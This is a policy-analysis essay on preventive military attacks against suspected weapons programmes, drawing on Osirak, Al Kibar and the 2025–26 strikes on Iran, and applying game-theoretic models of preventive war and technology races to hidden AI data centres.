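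The failure of 1991 contributed to the mistake of 2003 by giving officials a reason to disbelieve inspectors who found nothing. Saddam's obstruction in the 1990s, which Coe and Vaynman attribute largely to fear for his own safety, gave them another. The false reports came from a defector and some documents, the same kinds of source that had exposed real programmes. A tip can tell inspectors where to look, but a government that acts on a tip alone has little protection against lies and forgeries.

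### Osirak and Al Kibar

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha. Israel knew exactly where the reactor was and that Iraq had not yet started it. Iraq's intentions for it were less certain. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, French technicians were working there, and experts still disagree about how easily Iraq could have used it to make plutonium for bombs.

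The attack ended Iraq's work with that reactor, which France never rebuilt. But Iraq then turned to uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor, and increased its nuclear staff from hundreds to thousands. Supporters of the attack argue that without it Saddam might have had plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics answer that Iraq had only been keeping its options open, and that the attack led it to start a determined, secret weapons programme. Neither side can prove what would have happened without the attack, but Israel did destroy a reactor that inspectors could visit, and for a decade they did not detect the programme that followed.

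Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar is the strongest example in favour of preventive attack. Israel had photographs from inside the building and acted before the reactor was running. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting the plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it for that reason. Israel bombed it and did not publicly acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

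As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. It had depended on North Korea for the design and much of the equipment, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. Both probably contributed a good deal to the attack's success. Iraq had more money and more scientists of its own, and it switched to a different method.

### Iran since June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported clear evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations in the past, but no evidence of a current secret weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June.

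The attackers had very good information about Iran's declared programme, largely because inspectors had been measuring it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. The stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's "significant quantities", which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

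Inspectors had not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so nobody outside Iran had a reliable count of the centrifuges in storage. On 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). As the strikes started, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect equipment and material and would explain them later (Arms Control Association, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*).

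The bombs badly damaged the known plants. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that they had destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, all those installed at Iran's three enrichment sites (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). It was much harder to tell how far this set Iran back. The table combines figures from Croucher's *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* (2026) and Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

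| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Before June 2025 | Iran needs 3 to 6 months to build a bomb |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | Days after the US strikes | A setback of a few months |
| Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth | Late June 2025 | A setback of years |
| President Trump | Late June 2025 | A setback of decades |
| Pentagon spokesman | Early July 2025 | A setback of one to two years |
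| US intelligence agencies | Later in summer 2025 | Iran needs about 9 to 12 months |
| US intelligence agencies | May 2026, after two months of a second war | No change |

If the intelligence agencies were right, the attacks of 2025 added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. Their estimate is only of how fast Iran could build one if it tried. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and the agencies and the IAEA believe it stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Israel's killing of nuclear scientists makes the estimate less certain still, because Iran may find it harder to build a bomb that works.

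The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The new war had little effect on the estimate, partly because most American strikes hit other targets. Eric Brewer, a former senior intelligence analyst on Iran, told Reuters that Iran probably still had all its nuclear material, too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The IAEA and Western powers had also believed in February that most of the 60 per cent uranium was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

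Some of the programme may have gone deeper underground. Croucher reports that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, after the first bombing. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. In November analysts drew attention to another buried site, at Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan, where visible work had begun in December 2025. As at Fordow and Al Kibar, satellite images showed the construction but not its purpose. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, quotes an analyst who thinks the site could be a missile base.

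The attacks also ended most of the monitoring. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, agreed on new inspection procedures in September, and cancelled that agreement in November. By June 2026 the agency could not give the size, composition or location of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. It had used commercial satellite images to watch vehicles come and go at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not check what the vehicles carried.

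Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before November 2026. The agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material. The agency traditionally aims to detect a diversion of this kind of material within a month, but by November 2026 it had not checked the material for about seventeen months.

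Iran's intentions may have changed as well. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested in September that the war might be strengthening Iran's case for building a weapon. The attacks have so far slowed the programme without ending it, and have left outsiders knowing much less about what remains.

### Lessons that carry over to data centres

Insiders should also be important in finding hidden data centres, as they were in finding nuclear programmes. People have to build a secret data centre, supply its chips and keep it running, and any of them could defect or leave documents on a laptop. A small staff would give investigators fewer such chances.

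Finding a secret data centre would prove less than finding a secret nuclear facility. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, so its discovery is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Companies keep quiet about data centres for ordinary commercial reasons, and armed forces do so for reasons unrelated to frontier AI. As evidence, an undeclared data centre is more like Iraq's aluminium tubes, which also had an innocent use, than like Fordow.

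Inspectors looking for hidden AI training would also be unable to rely on physical traces. At Al Kibar, nuclear inspectors found uranium particles after Syria had demolished the reactor and removed the debris. A training run leaves records, but the owner can erase them, and the chips look the same afterwards whatever they computed.

An accurate count could be as useful for AI chips as it was for uranium. The figure of 440.9 kg still sets an upper limit on estimates of how many bombs Iran could make from its old stock, even though nobody can find the uranium. An inventory of AI chips would set an upper limit on what a state could hide if an agreement collapsed, but better algorithms would make that limit less informative every year.

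Chips are harder to move before an attack than enriched uranium. All of Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium, as stored, would take up only about an eighth of a cubic metre, although safety requires dividing it among many containers. Ten thousand H100s in standard eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes. The model trained on them is far easier to move than either, so an attack on a data centre could destroy a great deal of computing power without destroying the model, which is more valuable than the chips.

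How quickly the owner recovers would depend on who can replace the chips. Syria relied on a foreign supplier and did not rebuild, while Iraq and Iran had enough expertise of their own to continue in other ways. A country that imports all its AI chips might be in Syria's position if its suppliers cut it off. China has its own chip industry, so its position would be closer to Iran's.

The nuclear cases also allowed more time for mistakes. Israel identified Al Kibar about six years after construction began and still destroyed it before it could produce any plutonium. An agency that took six years to identify a data centre would probably be several years too late, since a state could build the site and complete a forbidden training run in less than three years.

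Iran's reaction to the bombing shows a risk in any agreement that relies on inspectors and threatens force against cheats. The attacks of June 2025 left 13 declared facilities undamaged, but inspectors got into only the three at Bushehr in the three months before the IAEA's June 2026 report. A government that bombed one suspicious data centre might likewise lose its meters, cameras and inspectors at all the others.

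## Whether uncertainty makes an attack on a rival's AI project more likely

Before bombing a suspicious data centre, a government would have to judge how likely it is that the site matters, how much an attack would achieve and what harm could follow. Political scientists have modelled this choice for nuclear programmes. Their results suggest that uncertainty about a rival can lead a government to attack harmless targets, but can also lead it to decide that an attack is not worthwhile.

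### When an attack pays

On average, a preventive attack pays if

p × s × L > C

where

- p is how likely the attacker thinks it is that a decisive project exists
- s is the chance that an attack stops the project
- L is the loss that the attacker avoids if it does
- C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation.

Suppose L is 100 and C is 20. If s is 0.5, the attack is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.4. If the rival has hidden sites that reduce s to 0.25, p must exceed 0.8. If s is 0.2 or lower, the attack is not worthwhile even if the attacker is certain that the project exists.

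Concealment can therefore make an attack more or less attractive. It may make the rival look guilty, which raises p, but it also leaves the attacker with fewer known targets, which lowers s. An attack becomes more attractive only if p rises by a larger factor than s falls. If p doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while s falls from 0.5 to 0.4, p × s rises from 0.15 to 0.24, and the attack becomes worthwhile. If s falls to 0.25 instead, p × s stays at 0.15 and the attack is still not worthwhile.

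Which effect is stronger depends mostly on what the rival is hiding. Hiding the purpose of a known building raises suspicion without protecting the building, while hiding the locations of sites protects them and, if the secrecy is complete, may not even arouse suspicion. A government is therefore most tempted to attack when a rival has one large, visible data centre and refuses to explain it. Finding one of several hidden sites would make the attacker almost certain that a project exists, but s would stay low if the attacker did not know where the others were.

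The rule is also very sensitive to L. If the attacker thinks a rival's success would be ten times worse, so that L is 1,000, then at s = 0.5 it would attack on a suspicion of just over 4 per cent. Governments' beliefs about what superintelligence could do may therefore affect the risk of war as much as any evidence about data centres.

### Why hidden arming can cause a war

The rule treats p as given, but a rival decides whether to start a project partly by guessing what would provoke an attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this interaction. One state can invest in a weapon that will make it stronger later. The other may or may not see signs of the investment before the weapon is ready, and can start a preventive war.

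If the coming shift in power would harm the watching state less than a war would, it never attacks. If the shift would harm it more but the other state's investment is easy to see, there is still no war, because the threat of attack deters the investment. War becomes possible when the shift is large and the investment is hard to see. If the watching state never attacked without evidence, the other state could safely invest in secret and would do so. If it always attacked, the other state would not invest, leaving no reason to attack. Neither policy is stable, so in equilibrium the other state sometimes invests in secret and the watching state sometimes attacks without proof.

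In a simplified version of this argument, the two sides settle where p equals C ÷ (s × L). If p were lower, the watching state would not attack, so its rival would arm more often. If p were higher, the watching state would always attack, so its rival would arm less often. The table uses the same values as before, L = 100 and C = 20.

| Chance that an attack works | Suspicion at which an attack breaks even | Share of attacks without proof that hit a state with no project |
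|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Below 20% | Never | No attacks |

Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude from their full model that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. A government that can destroy any data centre it finds will deter most covert projects, so most of the sites that still look suspicious will be harmless.

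Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and their model helps explain why a rational government might attack on poor evidence. But the model assumes that the watching state judges the odds correctly, which American officials did not do in the case of the aluminium tubes. An innocent state would also have good reason to prove its innocence if it could do so with little risk or effort. Saddam's fear of inspectors shows why a state may think the risk too great.

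### How suspicion grows without news

The simple rule ignores that a government can also wait and see. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a weapons programme that must pass through an early stage and a late stage. In each period the programme may advance or remain stuck, depending partly on luck, and the watching state may or may not learn which stage it has reached. Before every period, the watching state can attack or offer a peaceful division of whatever the two states are disputing.

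Once the watching state knows that the programme is in its late stage, and if the two have no agreement to stop it, it attacks if

F × λ × (D − K) > 1 − w

where

- λ is the chance that a late-stage programme succeeds in the next period
- D is how far success would reduce the watching state's chance of winning a war
- K is what a war would cost both sides together
- w is what the watching state can expect from a war now, after its own costs, if everything in dispute is worth 1
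- F is the weight it gives to the future.

The left side is what the watching state would lose later if the programme succeeded, beyond what a war would cost. The right side is the most the other state could concede in the meantime to prevent an attack. Suppose a year's delay makes any gain worth 10 per cent less, which gives F = 9, and let D = 0.4, K = 0.2 and w = 0.8. The watching state attacks if the programme has more than an 11 per cent chance of succeeding each year. It never attacks if the shift in power is no larger than the combined cost of war.

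Until the watching state learns which stage the programme is in, it has to estimate. It attacks when it learns that the programme is in the late stage, or after enough periods without news. Bas and Coe's appendix gives a formula for how suspicion grows, and the table applies it to a programme with a 30 per cent chance each year of getting through the early stage.

| Years without news | Suspicion if the late stage is slow (10% chance of success a year) | Suspicion if the late stage is quick (50% a year) |
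|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 2 | 47% | 27% |
| 5 | 77% | 38% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% |

When the late stage is slow, a programme can easily remain in it undetected, so suspicion keeps rising. When the late stage is quick, a programme that had reached it would probably have finished by now. The lack of any sign that it has finished suggests that it is still in the early stage, so suspicion never exceeds 43 per cent.

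The attack rule can be applied to these figures if p is taken as the chance that the programme is in its late stage. At s = 0.5, p passes the 40 per cent threshold in the second year if the late stage is slow, and in the seventh if it is quick. If hidden sites raise the threshold to 80 per cent, the attack comes in the sixth year in the slow case and never in the quick one. Hiding the sites therefore delays or prevents the attack without giving the watching state any reassuring evidence.

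Such a war can be a mistake even though both sides reason correctly, because the programme may never have left its early stage. Luck also matters a great deal, since the crisis passes if news arrives in time that the programme has made little progress.

The historical evidence fits part of the model. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises Bas and Coe's test on 219 cases. Preventive attacks followed in about 6 per cent of cases where intelligence estimates put a bomb less than four years away, compared with 1.9 per cent where it was further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when a bomb seemed near. But attacks were rare even then, so the percentages rest on only a handful of them.

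*Peaceful Uncertainty* offers one reason for so much restraint. Models of preventive war usually assume that states can foresee how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that states estimate future shifts from past and present strength and revise those estimates over time, and it finds that fewer wars occur. Some still do, because a state that expects to grow stronger cannot reliably promise not to exploit its strength. For AI, this suggests that doubts about whether a lead will last, or what it would be worth, make an attack less likely. In the simple rule, these are doubts about L, while the earlier models concern doubts about what the rival is doing.

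### What is different about an AI project

Bas and Coe's model, like Coe and Vaynman's, assumes that everyone learns of a success immediately. If a state can keep a powerful AI model secret, a lack of news may mean that the project has already succeeded. In the example with the quick late stage, five years without news would imply a 73 per cent chance of this, a 17 per cent chance that the project was in the early stage, and only a 10 per cent chance that it was in the late stage. A government that waited for strong suspicion before attacking would usually be too late.

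A government that understands this has less reason to wait for a warning. It might attack early, on weak evidence, or decide that an attack is no longer useful and prepare for the rival's success. If an intelligence recursion took only weeks, the government would have little time to choose.

The late stage may also be hard to recognise, because AI research can become autonomous gradually. Two agencies could agree on how many chips a site has but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

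Copies of the weights make s smaller once training has finished. Suppose an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 51 per cent if there are three copies, 33 per cent if there are five and 17 per cent if there are eight. With L = 100 and C = 20, an attack meant to eliminate a model with eight copies would never be worthwhile. Destroying the chips could still limit how widely the owner uses the model, but that is worth less to the attacker than preventing the model from existing. Attackers therefore have a reason to strike during training, before backups of a finished model exist, which is also when the model's capabilities are hardest to predict.

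The greatest difference from Iraq and Syria is that the United States, China and Russia have nuclear weapons. Suppose the harm to the attacker from nuclear retaliation is 1,000, ten times the harm from the rival's success. Each percentage point of retaliation risk then adds 10 to C. At s = 0.5, a 2 per cent risk raises the suspicion needed for an attack from 40 to 80 per cent. With a 3 per cent risk, an attack is not worthwhile even if the attacker is certain about the project.

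This restraint weakens if a government fears the rival's AI as much as nuclear war. If L is also 1,000, a 5 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation brings C to 70, and an attack is worthwhile once suspicion exceeds 14 per cent. Nuclear weapons probably protect AI projects well against a government that expects to lose some influence, but less well against one that expects to lose everything.

A state may gain from sabotage even when it would not gain from a missile strike. Suppose a cyberattack brings the attacker a loss of 2 and, because it only delays the project, has a 0.3 probability of averting a loss of 20 if the attacker's suspicion is correct. The attacker can then expect to gain if the probability that it is right about the project is above one third. Low-level attacks on suspected projects are therefore more likely than bombing, and also more likely to hit innocent projects.

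### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iran attacked data centres with drones after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and another landed close enough to an AWS site in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from fighting the fires (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

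EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* reports that the affected services included the ride-hailing company Careem, the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, and two large banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and Emirates NBD. At first the disruption was limited to the region, partly because AWS divides each region into separate zones with spare capacity. But Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS warned recovery would take a long time.

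In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. In July Iran claimed to have hit what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise* (2026). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

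Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The American armed forces run some of their computing on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that it is not known whether the strikes affected that work, and describes the strikes as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict.

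The strikes show that drones can put large data centres out of action for months. An attacker may not need to hit the computers, since cooling equipment and generators stand in the open. Destroying the information was harder. AWS permanently lost only data that had no copy elsewhere, and the owner of a valuable model would be more careful to keep copies. The strikes are not an example of preventive war against an AI project. The war had already begun, so attacking another target added relatively little to the consequences Iran faced, and the sites were ordinary cloud facilities whose locations were known.

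*AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. If other countries build data centres underground to protect them from drones, the sites will also be harder to see. Inspectors could then no longer treat an underground site as strong evidence of a covert project.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Models of technology races complicate the case for preventing mistaken attacks by letting rivals see more of each other's AI projects. *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down but reduce the chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins.

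A version with two teams shows how information can add to the danger. Each team has a capability and a safety level between 0 and 1, and every level of capability is equally likely. The team with the higher capability minus safety wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. Each team regards a victory by the other as no better than a disaster.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because if it took more precautions, the other team could win by taking fewer. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

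The average combines two very different situations. If the teams learn that they are almost level, both drop nearly all their precautions, but a team that learns it is far ahead can be careful. In this example, information reduces the danger when the lead exceeds 0.5, which happens in a quarter of all races.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find the same two opposing effects in a more general model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. They add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Rivals are in such a race if they believe a few months' lead in automated AI research could decide the outcome. In late 2026, Chinese models appear to be only months behind American ones, so full disclosure might confirm that the race is close.

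These models cover accidents in a race, not attacks, and their teams cannot agree to slow down. What happens when rivals become more open depends on what they reveal:

- Evidence that a state has no forbidden project lowers p. This is the information that would have prevented the invasion of Iraq if American officials had believed it.
- Evidence of how far a project has progressed can calm a rival that learns it is far from finished. It can also speed up the race, or provoke an attack if success seems near.
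- Details of where the chips and backups are raise s, which makes an attack more likely to work.

The safest disclosure would prove compliance while revealing as little as possible about progress and location. This is a reason, besides the fear of spying, for the filtered monitoring that Daley proposes. A treaty such as Plan A deliberately makes data centres easy to destroy in order to deter cheating, even though this raises s.

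Bas and Coe find that better monitoring may also encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. Chicago Policy Review explains that a government may relax when it learns that another country's programme is still at an early stage, and the programme may then advance faster than expected. In that case, better information prevents a war, but the other country gets the weapon.

### Choices for a government that cannot verify

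A government that suspects a rival but cannot check has at least six options, and can combine several of them.

The best reason to wait is that the evidence may improve, whereas a government cannot undo an attack. Suppose p and s are both 0.5, with L = 100 and C = 20. Attacking today has an average net benefit of 5. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal whether the project is real, and that a real project has a 10 per cent chance of finishing within that year. The government would then attack only if the project turned out to be real, and the average net benefit would rise to 13.5. Waiting would remain the better choice unless the chance of finishing within the year exceeded two thirds. The argument against waiting is that the evidence may not improve. The project could succeed in secret, or the government could spend the year arguing about the same ambiguous images.

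One advantage of racing is that a government doesn't need to know what its rival is doing. If its own AI stays well ahead, it can tolerate a hidden rival project that has much less computing power. But a race encourages both sides to neglect safety, and the state that races may itself appear to be seeking dominance. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to others. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes another danger, from the state that is behind. In a moderately hostile rivalry, that state avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, but if it is capable and faces a bitter enemy, it may gamble on the technology earlier.

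Spying can help even when it finds nothing. If a government's agents would discover 60 per cent of real projects, a fruitless search should lower its suspicion that a project exists from 50 to 29 per cent, below the threshold for an attack in the original example. If they would discover only 20 per cent, suspicion falls only to 44 per cent, which is still above the threshold. A fruitless search is reassuring only if the government knows roughly how good its agents are, and nobody has measured that for hidden data centres. The main argument against spying, made by Arnold, is that it can itself cause a crisis.

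Sabotage can delay a project at a much lower cost than a missile strike, and a government can stop if new evidence shows that it was wrong. Sabotage is most useful if the government has a plan for the time gained, such as completing a negotiation or protecting its own infrastructure. But a developer with good backups may recover within days and then hide the project better. The victim will also look for the attacker's way in and close it, so a government that sabotages a weak project this year may have no way into a dangerous one next year.

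A government can offer transparency without waiting for its rival to do the same. For example, it could invite foreign experts into one of its data centres to test monitoring equipment. If the government has no covert project, this lowers the rival's suspicion and so the risk that the rival attacks. But the rival may give nothing in return, and the visitors may learn things that help the rival compete or choose targets.

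In a separate model of bargaining, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may reject an early offer and carry on. *The IAEA Solution* describes a different bargain, in which the leading state shares other technical discoveries and the state behind gives up a dangerous line of work. Each side has a reason to keep such a bargain, even without a court to enforce it. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither very wide nor very narrow.

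The case for a military strike is strongest when the project is real and close to success, its chips are in one known place, no copies of the model exist elsewhere, and every milder option has failed. An attack might then be the last chance to prevent a permanent loss. Israel's attack on Al Kibar came fairly close to meeting these conditions, though the reactor was not yet running. For AI, a government would need detailed knowledge of the rival's chips, backups and progress, and with that knowledge it could almost certainly verify the rival's compliance with limits. Without it, the government would risk war with a nuclear power to destroy a building that might be serving customers, or whose most valuable contents might already be elsewhere.
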